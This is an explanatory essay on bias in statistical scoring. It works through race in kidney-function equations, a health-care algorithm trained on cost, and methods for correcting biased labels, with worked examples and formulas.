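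Researchers measure the filtration rate by injecting a tracer and tracking how quickly the kidneys remove it. This is too laborious for routine care, so laboratories estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly. But its level also depends on how much the body produces, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels.

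The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published the standard equation in 2009. It pooled ten studies with directly measured filtration rates for 8,254 people and regressed the logarithm of the measured rate on age, sex, whether the person was Black and the logarithm of creatinine. At the same measured rate, Black participants had more creatinine on average, so a given creatinine level indicated a higher filtration rate in a Black person. The race coefficient multiplied a Black patient's estimated rate by 1.159.

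For a 50-year-old man with 3.6 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation gives a rate of 18.5 if he isn't Black and 21.4 if he is. He can start to accumulate waiting time only in the first case.

### Three versions of the equation

In response to criticism, some hospitals deleted the race coefficient, which gave Black patients the same estimate as everyone else. CKD-EPI instead refitted the regression without race, so that the other coefficients could adjust. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. For the man in the example, deleting the coefficient gives a rate of 18.5 and the refitted equation gives 19.7, whatever his race.

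CKD-EPI compared the versions on 4,050 people from twelve studies, of whom 579 were Black. The table shows the median error (estimated rate minus measured rate) in ml per minute. The gap here is between medians, not means.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | +3.2 |
| 2009, race deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | −7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | −7.6 |

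The 2009 equation had no systematic error in either group on the data CKD-EPI used to fit it, as expected of a least squares regression that includes race. On the new data, it overestimated Black participants' rates by 3.7. Deleting race turned this into an underestimate almost twice as large. Refitting the equation without race halved the underestimate, but only by raising everyone's estimates by about 3.5. This made the other participants' estimates too high, so the gap between the two groups' errors did not shrink.

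The refitted equation looks better when judged by the share of estimates within 30 per cent of the measured rate. With the 2009 equation, that share was 85.1 per cent for Black participants and 89.5 per cent for the others. With the refitted equation, it was 87.2 and 86.5 per cent. Errors of more than 30 per cent thus became about equally common in both groups, even though the typical errors now ran in opposite directions.

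### Where the omitted effect goes

The arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented car insurer. Suppose that a customer's monthly claims Y follow

Y = a + βX + γS + ε,

where X is the distance driven, S is 1 for men and 0 for women, and ε is noise that averages zero for both at any distance. If the insurer regresses claims on distance alone, gender becomes an omitted variable. Let Ŝ be the best linear prediction of S from X. Least squares credits γŜ to distance and leaves γ(S − Ŝ) in the error term, so in a large sample the prediction error is

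Ŷ − Y = −γ(S − Ŝ) − ε.

When S has two values, the group error gap is the covariance between S and the error, divided by the variance of S. The remainder S − Ŝ is uncorrelated with Ŝ, so its covariance with S is simply its own variance. That is (1 − R²) times the variance of S, where R² is the share of S's variance that X explains. Therefore

group error gap = −γ(1 − R²).

Suppose men cost 10 euros a month more than women who drive the same distance, and distance explains 20 per cent of the variance in gender. The gap is then −10 × 0.8 = −8 euros, so the insurer underestimates men's monthly claims by 8 euros relative to women's. The same formula applies with many inputs, where R² is the share of the variance in gender that they explain together.

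The errors average zero over all customers, so the relative sizes of the groups determine how the gap is split between them. If half the customers are men, the mean errors are −4 euros for men and +4 for women. If only a tenth are men and R² is still 0.2, the mean errors are −7.2 and +0.8. When CKD-EPI reweighted its data to vary the proportion of Black participants from 0 to 100 per cent, the error in each group likewise changed while the gap between the groups stayed the same.

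### Proxies and causes

The formula also explains why refitting the kidney equation did so little: the remaining inputs are poor proxies for race. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang et al., 2021) covers 1,248 Americans with chronic kidney disease. Its averages for each racial group imply that creatinine alone explains only 2 to 3 per cent of the variance in race, and the groups hardly differed in age or sex.

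Even a weak proxy for race can mislead when an equation is applied to new people. In the data behind the 2009 and 2021 equations, Black participants were on average 8.5 years older than the others, so age was weakly correlated with race. When race is left out, the estimate falls by 0.62 per cent for each year of age instead of 0.71 per cent, which raises the estimates of older people relative to younger ones. But in the data that CKD-EPI used for testing, Black participants were four years younger than the others, so the smaller decline with age slightly widened the gap that it had narrowed in the original data.

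Adding a strong proxy for race closes most of the error gap, but it may amount to putting race back in the equation. Hsu and colleagues replaced race with each person's percentage of African genetic ancestry, which explains about 95 per cent of the variance in reported race. According to the formula, 5 per cent of the original effect then remains in the gap. In their data, an equation with creatinine, age and sex alone underestimated Black participants' rates by a median of 3.99. Adding race reduced this to 1.11, and adding ancestry reduced it to 1.33. A small error gap is therefore not evidence that a score excludes information about the sensitive variable.

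A better remedy is to measure the factors for which race is a proxy, because this reduces γ itself. Hsu and colleagues tried adding height, several measures of body composition and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine to the equation. Without them, Black participants had measured filtration rates 12.8 per cent higher than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The best combination of the extra measurements reduced the difference only to 8.7 per cent, leaving most of it unexplained.

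Measuring cystatin C worked much better. This protein also builds up when the kidneys filter slowly, and at a given filtration rate its level was nearly the same in Black and other participants. With γ close to zero, leaving out race creates almost no gap. An equation based on cystatin C, age and sex underestimated the rate by a median of 0.33 for Black participants and 0.29 for the others. In CKD-EPI's test, an equation combining creatinine and cystatin C without race had a gap of −3.0, less than half that of the refitted creatinine equation.

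All these comparisons assume that the measured rate is accurate. Proxies can do harm when the recorded outcome is faulty, as when a health-care algorithm uses cost to represent illness. In the company whose supervisors deduct 2 points from every woman's rating, γ is −2 and is due entirely to prejudice. Leaving out gender gives a gap of 2(1 − R²) against the ratings. Adding the ratings' own error of −2 gives a gap of −2R² against the true quality of the work. Better proxies for gender raise R², which shrinks the gap the company can see but widens the gap against true quality.

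### Error gaps from accurate data

The omitted variable need not be the sensitive one. Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, define bias as the group error gap and ask whether it can arise when the labels are accurate and the sample is representative. They show that it can, if the model omits an input whose average differs between groups. For a kept input X₁ and an omitted input X₂ with effect β₂, the gap is

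−β₂(D₂ − δD₁),

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the groups' averages of X₁ and X₂, and δ is the slope from regressing X₂ on X₁. The gap disappears if the kept input predicts the whole group difference in the omitted one. If X₂ is the sensitive variable itself, the expression reduces to −γ(1 − R²).

Fu and colleagues also prove that a correctly specified model has no gap, even if its inputs are strongly correlated with group membership, and conclude that such correlation is not a problem in itself. But the proof assumes that the noise averages zero in each group, so that the inputs account for every systematic difference between the groups. The kidney equations without race do not meet this assumption because creatinine, age and sex do not account for the whole difference.

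In the simulations, two groups of 10,000 people had the same average X₁, but their average X₂ differed by 2. When a linear model used both inputs, the groups' average prediction errors differed by about 0.002. Omitting X₂ increased this gap to 2.02, but the average error over the whole population remained practically zero, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the gap.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a gap of only 0.98 when given X₁ alone, probably because the researchers tested it on the same people they had trained it on, whose outcomes it had partly memorised. On new data, the gap would be 2, because X₁ had exactly the same distribution in both groups and any model that used only X₁ would give them the same average prediction. The smaller gap therefore does not mean that flexible models need fewer inputs.

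They also fitted a straight line to curved data and report a gap of 0.75 with no input missing. Their printed settings imply a gap of zero, so the figure is doubtful, but they are right that fitting the wrong shape can create a gap between groups. Suppose the outcome is X² for everyone. In one group, half the people have X = 0 and half have X = 2. In a second group of equal size, everyone has X = 1. The best straight line through the combined data is 2X − 0.5. It underpredicts the first group by 0.5 on average and overpredicts the second by 0.5, even though both groups have the same average X and the outcome depends only on X.

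### Fitting with the variable and averaging it out

Refitting without S also lets the other inputs absorb part of its effect. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts mortality from weight but not sex. Because women are lighter and die less often, the algorithm makes weight look more dangerous than it is.

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed an alternative in 2011. The analyst fits the regression with S, so that each input gets credit only for its own effect, and then gives everyone the population average of S when making predictions. If p is the share of people with S = 1, the score is

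a + βX + γp.

Actuaries have proposed the same step, which they call discrimination-free insurance pricing. For each set of other characteristics, the insurer estimates one price for men and one for women, then charges everyone a weighted average of the two, with the same weights for all customers.

To compare the methods, suppose half the insurer's customers are men, who drive 100 km a month more than women on average. The standard deviation of distance is 100 km within each gender, so R² is 0.2. Each extra 100 km adds 5 euros to monthly claims, and being a man adds 10 euros, so men's claims are 15 euros higher on average. The last column shows the mean squared error that each method adds to the unavoidable noise.

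| Method | Charge per 100 km | Men's average score minus women's | Group error gap | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep gender | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit without gender | 7 | 7 | −8 | 20 |
| Fit with gender, then average it out | 5 | 5 | −10 | 25 |
| Fit with gender, then delete it | 5 | 5 | −10 | 50 |
| Remove gender from distance, then fit | 5 | 0 | −15 | 56 |

With refitting, drivers pay 7 euros per 100 km, including 2 euros because people who drive long distances are more likely to be men. Women who drive a lot pay this surcharge too. Averaging gender out removes the surcharge but widens the error gap from −8 to −10, because distance no longer compensates for any of the missing gender effect. Setting S's weight to zero in instrumental regression involves the same choice. Deletion leaves the same gap as averaging, but all the error falls on men and the insurer's total estimate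 is too low.

The last row uses Komiyama and Shimao's approach, which removes from each input the part that S predicts linearly. Men and women then have the same average score, so the error gap equals the full 15-euro difference in their claims. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) extend this approach to data that do not record the sensitive variable. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from the other inputs, regress the inputs on those probabilities and fit the model to the residuals. They also derive how much this reduces predictive power.

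The 2021 kidney equation is close to the 2009 equation with race averaged out. Deleting the race coefficient from the 2009 equation lowered the median error for Black participants by 10.8, from +3.7 to −7.1. Black people made up 31.5 per cent of the data behind the equation, so averaging out race instead of deleting the coefficient would make everyone's estimate higher by about 0.315 × 10.8 = 3.4. Refitting the equation without race raised estimates by almost exactly that amount. Refitting and averaging differ only to the extent that the other inputs act as proxies for race, which they hardly did here.

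Averaging has a legal drawback because the analyst must collect the sensitive variable and use it to fit the model. Xiang notes that American anti-discrimination law strongly favors decisions that are blind to protected characteristics. In 2019 the US housing department proposed shielding housing algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither those characteristics nor close proxies for them, but it dropped the idea in 2020. When the recorded outcome is accurate, removing close proxies lowers R², which widens the error gap.

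### Diagnoses and waiting lists

An estimate of kidney function can hurt a patient by being too low or too high, so the sign of the gap in error between groups does not show which group is worse off. If the estimate is too low, a patient may get treatment and a place on the transplant list earlier, but may also get an unnecessary diagnosis or lose access to drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. If it is too high, doctors may miss kidney disease or prescribe those drugs to someone who should not take them.

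CKD-EPI projected that replacing the 2009 equation with the 2021 one would add about 600,000 Black adults to the count of Americans with chronic kidney disease and remove about 3.1 million non-Black adults. Deleting race from the 2009 equation would affect Black patients more. The NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* summarises a study of 9,522 Black American adults, in which deleting race raised the prevalence of the disease from 14.9 to 18.4 per cent. It could also move 29.1 per cent of those who already had the disease to a more severe stage.

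The direction of the harm is clearer for transplants, because an estimate that is too high delays when a patient starts to accumulate waiting time. In July 2022 the national transplant network, the OPTN, required race-neutral estimates for new registrations. A further policy took effect in January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023). It gives Black candidates already on the list the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation, if they meet the OPTN's criteria.

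Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated this policy in March 2026 using records of 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years, HealthDay reports. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), according to ConsultantLive. The study compares trends before and after the change, so other events at the time could have contributed to the increase. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that transplant centres have applied the policy unevenly.

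Correcting past scores also requires past data. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients at one centre who were eligible for extra waiting time. Only 109 received it, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

### The dispute over the coefficient

Hsu and colleagues oppose removing race from equations based on creatinine. They argue that removing it makes estimates systematically wrong for Black patients, by enough to affect when doctors stop the diabetes drug metformin, withhold contrast agents for scans or start dialysis. In their data, estimates came within 10 per cent of the measured filtration rate for 42 per cent of Black participants when the equation included race, and for 31 per cent when it did not.

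Critics reply that race is a social category and that treating it as a biological input can reinforce false beliefs about the body. The equation also requires every patient to be classed as Black or not, whatever their ancestry. The size of the race effect also depends on who takes part in the study. An earlier equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2 per cent and the 2009 one by 15.9 per cent, while the figure calculated from Hsu and colleagues' data is 12.8 per cent. A biological constant should not vary this much, although differences in the patients and methods may explain some of the variation. Hsu and colleagues themselves say that social or economic factors may account for the association.

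Sorting patients into only "Black" and "not Black" can also hide errors within each category. According to *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population*, preliminary data showed that the 2009 equation considerably overestimated filtration in Indians, whom it treats as "not Black". The average error across all "not Black" patients would not reveal this.

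The best choice may depend on the population. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that a European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, partly because Europe has proportionally fewer Black people. Used this way, the 2009 equation is more accurate than the 2021 equation for most European patients, but it underestimates kidney function in Black patients by more. In the United States, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions abandoning race-based tools.

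Plaintiffs in a proposed class action accuse UNOS, the organisation that has run the transplant network, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment in the old scores. UNOS replies that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

CKD-EPI and Hsu's team disagree about creatinine, but *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that both see cystatin C as a way to get accurate estimates without race. The cystatin C test costs more, and laboratories still need to standardise it. More accurate estimates also might not equalise access to transplants. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes a study of the waiting time that patients can accumulate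 before dialysis. The race-free creatinine equation might reduce the racial difference most, the study found, while a difference remained under the equation that combines creatinine and cystatin C. An earlier study by the same lead researcher suggested listing Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients, which would move race from the estimate to the listing decision.

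## A health-care algorithm trained on cost

Researchers could check the kidney equations against directly measured kidney function. Most institutions have no such check and train their models on whatever their records contain. A 2019 study of an American health-care algorithm showed how misleading those records can be. The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but the Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score.

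### What the algorithm predicted

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and the attention of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that is typical of these tools.

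The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because sicker people generally need more care, insurers record costs precisely, and saving money is one aim of the programmes. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

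The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

### Equal costs, unequal health

Outside researchers rarely learn how a company built its algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later costs and health, so they could compare patients with similar scores on both outcomes:

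| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. A company that checked the scores only against costs would find little wrong, because the algorithm underpredicted Black patients' costs only slightly. They cost 3 or 4 per cent more than white patients with similar scores.

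The number of conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because the records include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also show that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their level of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which, according to earlier research, implies a difference of about 30 per cent in mortality.

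To see how this affected who got a place in the programme, the researchers simulated a different selection. They compared white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would probably change the share by less, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which an algorithm would have to predict, and never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one.

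### The two parts of the error

Splitting the prediction error requires expressing health in dollars. Let the target T be the average cost of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions as the patient. The label Y is the patient's actual cost and Ŷ is the predicted cost, so the error Ŷ − T is the sum of Ŷ − Y and Y − T.

At the median score, the gap in the first part (Black minus white) is about −$152, which is the difference in actual costs with the sign reversed. The gap in the second part is much larger. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If that average applied at the median score, the two parts would add up to a gap of about −$1,950 against the target, and an audit against recorded costs would detect less than a tenth of it.

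The cost difference falls to $1,144 when the patients compared have the same specific illnesses, not just the same number of illnesses. Using white patients as the standard assumes that the health system spends the right amount on them.

The cost label understates Black patients' needs, but only a comparison of Black and white patients in equal health shows this. Overall, Black patients cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more active conditions, an average of 1.9 against 1.2. They also had slightly higher scores.

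The lower spending could have several causes. Even insured patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off from work and child care. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

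### Why a more accurate prediction would not help

Suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual costs, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally ill white patients. A white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four would then both cost $5,400. An algorithm that predicted costs exactly would give them the same score. More data or a more flexible model would bring the predictions closer to actual costs, and therefore closer to ranking these two patients equally.

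Adding race to the inputs would not help much. It could correct the 3 or 4 per cent by which the algorithm underpredicted Black patients' costs, but training on cost would not produce any further correction. The algorithm already used the previous year's costs, which probably brought most of the effect of lower spending into the score even without race as an input.

In a regression of cost on the number of conditions, the error term averages $1,801 lower for Black patients than for white patients, so it is correlated with race. As with the biased supervisors' ratings, including race in the regression would only make the residuals uncorrelated with race.

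### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients in the top 3 per cent of each algorithm's scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
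|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm best predicted the label it was trained on, but none did very badly on the others, so a developer could have justified choosing any of the three on accuracy. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was almost twice as large with the last algorithm as with the first.

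Doctors made the final enrolment decision for many patients, but they did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9 per cent.

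The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and health, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

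### Measurement error and selection

In *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (2021), the economists Anirban Basu, Noah Hammarlund, Sara Khor and Aasthaa Bansal place such cases in a general framework. They first separate two kinds of discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination comes from the scores that guide the allocation of resources. Human discrimination occurs when whoever makes the final decision treats people with the same score differently. At the hospital, the cost label produced algorithmic discrimination, and the doctors' enrolment decisions could have added human discrimination.

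In this framework, algorithmic discrimination arises when measurement error combines with endogenous selection into the data. The error can be in the outcome, as with cost, or in the predictors, as with a noisy test score. The hospital's records are an example of selection because they contain only insured people with a primary care doctor there.

Basu and colleagues state that the absence of any of these phenomena would eliminate algorithmic discrimination. If they mean that removing just one is enough, the claim is too strong for the gap between groups in error measured against the target. The company with the biased supervisors has every employee in its data, and the ratings alone create a 2-point gap. Selection can widen or narrow such a gap, but the gap can exist without it.

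Their most practical result is that imposing equal error rates, or equalised odds, can increase discrimination when the outcome is mismeasured. In an invented example, half of 100 white patients and half of 100 Black patients are sick, and the label records whose care was expensive. The label matches health for every white patient, but 20 of the sick Black patients received too little care for it to be expensive. An algorithm selects 80 per cent of the sick and 20 per cent of the healthy in both groups, and selects sick Black patients at the same rate whether or not their care was expensive.

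| Patients selected | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Of the sick | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Of the healthy | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Of those recorded as expensive | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Of those recorded as inexpensive | 10 of 50 | 26 of 70 |

The algorithm has equal error rates when judged by health. But it appears to favour Black patients when judged by the cost label, because it selects 37 per cent of inexpensive Black patients and 20 per cent of inexpensive white patients. The hospital could equalise the rates against the label by giving places to some white patients the algorithm had rejected and withdrawing places from a few it had selected. It would then select 80 per cent of expensive patients and 37 per cent of inexpensive patients in each group. This fairness constraint would, however, create a new disparity, because about 19 healthy white patients would get extra care, compared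 with 10 healthy Black patients.

### The decision a person deserved

Obermeyer and colleagues could measure health separately from cost. Often no second measurement exists, so researchers have looked for assumptions that could replace it. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to recover the "desert decision", the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. Their method infers deserved decisions from the pattern of recorded ones, rather than asking experts for fair scores as Brotto and colleagues do.

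Let Y be the recorded decision, such as whether a bank approved a loan, and Y* the deserved one. S is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged group, and V contains characteristics that may legitimately affect the decision, such as income and past overdue payments. The method rests on three main assumptions:

- **Fairness of the deserved decision.** Among people with the same V, Y* does not depend on S.
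- **One-sided errors.** The bank never gives the disadvantaged group approvals it does not deserve, and never refuses the advantaged group approvals it does deserve.
- **An auxiliary variable.** V includes a variable Z that helps to predict the deserved decision but has no effect on how often the bank departs from it.

A small example shows why these assumptions are enough. Take men and women who are alike except that some have a clean repayment record (Z = 1) and others do not (Z = 0). Suppose the bank approves these shares:

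| | No clean record | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 60% |
| Men | 52% | 84% |

Let τ₀ be the share of applicants without a clean record who deserve a loan, and τ₁ the share of those with one. The bank's only errors with women are wrongful refusals, which affect the same fraction of deserving women whatever their record. Women with a clean record are approved twice as often as other women, so τ₁ = 2τ₀. The bank's only errors with men are undeserved approvals, which affect the same fraction of undeserving men whatever their record. It refuses 16 per cent of men with a clean record and 48 per cent of other men, so 1 − τ₁ is a third of 1 − τ₀. Solving the two equations gives τ₀ = 0.4 and τ₁ = 0.8. The bank therefore refuses a quarter of the women who deserve a loan and approves a fifth of the men who do not.

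Zhang and colleagues measure overall unfairness by the probability that Y differs from Y*, the deserved decision. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and half of each group have a clean record, that probability is 11.5 per cent. They also show that the estimated rule, the probability of deserving approval given V, is the best predictor of Y* and is calibrated for both groups. Accuracy and fairness no longer conflict, because both are measured against Y*.

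The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose the bank treats men as before but gives women too little credit for a clean record, wrongly refusing 25 per cent of deserving women without one and 35 per cent of deserving women with one. Its approval rates for the two groups of women become 30 and 52 per cent. The same calculation now puts their deserved rates at 48 and 83 per cent, when the true rates are 40 and 80. All the estimates are valid probabilities, so the mistake can't be detected from the four approval rates. The choice of an auxiliary variable therefore needs an argument from outside the data, much like the choice of an instrument. Zhang and colleagues provide sensitivity analyses to show how far violations of the assumptions could change the results.

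The first assumption also involves a judgment about fairness. If women have lower incomes because employers discriminated against them, and income is part of V, the method treats the resulting refusals as deserved. It corrects the bank's prejudice but leaves historical bias in place. Zhang and colleagues mention that even a coin flip satisfies the assumption, so it cannot by itself define what anyone deserves.

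### Learning from labels with unknown errors

*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (2026) also assumes that an unbiased label exists and that errors have corrupted it at different rates in each group. It describes the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy as partly a category error, because researchers measure accuracy against the corrupted labels. If 60 of 100 women deserved a job and a prejudiced employer hired only 45 of those 60, a model that reproduces all 100 decisions is 100 per cent accurate when measured against the employer's decisions but 85 per cent accurate when measured against what the women deserved.

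The developer doesn't know how the errors arose, so the method is minimax: it optimises for the worst case among the possibilities considered. Training uses only the biased data and minimises the ordinary error on the recorded labels minus a correction that has an explicit formula. In experiments on partly artificial datasets, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution compared with unconstrained training. But the improvement depends on the assumed pattern of errors, which a developer with real records would have to justify.

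Real data with a credible unbiased benchmark are rare, but experiments on hiring come close to providing them. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used 40,208 fictitious résumés that economists had sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The economists varied the applicants' ages but kept their qualifications comparable, so fair employers would have called back each age group at the same rate. Employers called back 19 per cent of applicants aged about 30 and 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65.

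The experiment shows how many callbacks age affected, but not which ones, so Sariola and colleagues used a model to estimate how much age mattered for each résumé. They removed callbacks from the young applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age and gave callbacks to the older applicants who seemed to have been hurt most by theirs, until the two groups' callback rates were equal.

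They then trained classifiers to imitate employers and tested them on both the original and the repaired labels. The main measure was the difference between the false positive rates of young and older applicants. In a worked example, among applicants who received no callback, a classifier wrongly selects 30 of 100 young applicants and 20 of 100 older ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. Repairing 20 labels in each group changes these figures to 45 of 120 and 5 of 80, which raises the difference to 31 points even though the classifier has not changed.

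A common way to remove bias is to resample the training data until the groups have equal callback rates. Classifiers trained this way could look fair when tested against the employers' decisions but had a disparity of about 10 per cent when tested against the repaired labels. Training on repaired labels reduced disparity by up to 60 per cent compared with resampling. Some of this reduction may arise because the researchers repaired the training and test labels by the same method, so any mistakes in the repair would appear in both.

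Reintroducing selection bias into the data, to imitate ordinary hiring records, could reverse the sign of the measured disparity. A classifier that seemed to discriminate against younger applicants actually discriminated against older ones. Few employers could repair their own records this way, because real applicants' qualifications are not randomised and nobody knows what equal treatment would have produced.

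### Bias as a departure from the decision-maker's goal

All these methods try to predict a more suitable outcome than the recorded one. A more basic objection is that prediction error may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions treat bias as a departure from the decision-maker's goal, such as profit, and ignore the interests of disadvantaged groups. He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist who examines the system finds no discrimination, since the algorithm maximises profits as intended.

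Kasy supports the argument with a proof. Suppose that productivity is either 0 or 1 and the wage w is between the two. Regret R is the expected profit an employer loses by not knowing everyone's productivity. The difference between two groups' true positive rates, or between their false positive rates, is then at most

R / min(w, 1 − w) × (1/P₁ + 1/P₀),

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and have the productivity in question. If the wage is 0.5, the employer is wrong about 1 per cent of applicants and each share is a quarter, the limit is 8 percentage points. As the employer's mistakes disappear, so do the differences in error rates. The conflict between equal error rates and calibration disappears too.

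This result is weaker than Kasy's summary that profit maximisation implies fairness. It compares the employer with one who knows everyone's productivity, but real employers maximise profits using imperfect information. In the earlier test example, a college that selected as well as its scores allowed would admit two thirds of the capable applicants in group 1 and at most a third of those in group 0, so it would fail Cole's condition by a wide margin. Kasy's objection applies more directly to calibration and the group error gap, which a decision-maker can satisfy just by predicting its own target as well as possible.

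It does not apply to statistical parity, because a rule requiring equal treatment of groups ignores productivity. But Kasy notes that equal treatment can still leave welfare unequal, because it allows inequality within groups and because the same job or loan may be worth more to some people than to others. In *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, Narayanan (2026) also doubts that we can learn much about people's lives from statistical properties. He calls their relationship with real-world outcomes "nebulous" at best and wants researchers to study algorithms in the organisations that use them.

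Whether the hospital's algorithm supports Kasy's argument depends on what the hospital wanted. Kasy lists it as a case of a mismeasured outcome, in which the provider aimed to help the sickest patients but used a poor measure of sickness. On this reading, the bias departed from the provider's own goal. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, see it as a disagreement about the outcome, because the provider cares about cost. On that view, the algorithm served the provider's goal and passed the corresponding test while disadvantaging Black patients, which is what Kasy warns about.

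But an auditor need not adopt the decision-maker's goal. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by measuring error against health, which also suggested its cause. The manufacturer could then remove most of the excess by changing the label. Kasy accepts this use of bias measures. He thinks bias is worth studying as one mechanism that creates inequality, as long as nobody treats its absence as proof of a fair result.

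### Measuring effects on welfare

Kasy proposes asking how an algorithm changes the welfare of the people it scores. For each person, let Y¹ be their welfare with the treatment, such as a place in the care programme, and Y⁰ their welfare without it. An analyst estimates both for people with the same characteristics, then calculates the distribution of welfare that a different selection rule would produce. When comparing these distributions, the analyst can give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. For example, if social welfare is the average square root of individual welfare, raising one person's welfare from 4 to 9 counts as much as raising another's from 16 to 25.

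This would answer a question the hospital study left open. The programme selects patients on the assumption that the sickest benefit most, but the number of chronic conditions measures illness, not benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems widely consider such programmes effective, but they also ran checks to rule out that this one had a large effect on their health measures in the same year. The change from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent therefore describes a redistribution of places and gives little indication of how much health Black patients lost.

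The data for a welfare study are harder to obtain. Among people with the same characteristics, some must receive the treatment and others must not, for reasons unrelated to how much they would benefit. An algorithm that applies a fixed cutoff leaves no untreated people above it for comparison. Below the hospital's automatic threshold, doctors chose whom to enrol, perhaps using information missing from the records. Allocating some places by lottery would solve this, but a hospital might be reluctant to deny care to its sickest patients. The analyst must also decide how to measure welfare and how much more a gain should count for someone who is badly off.

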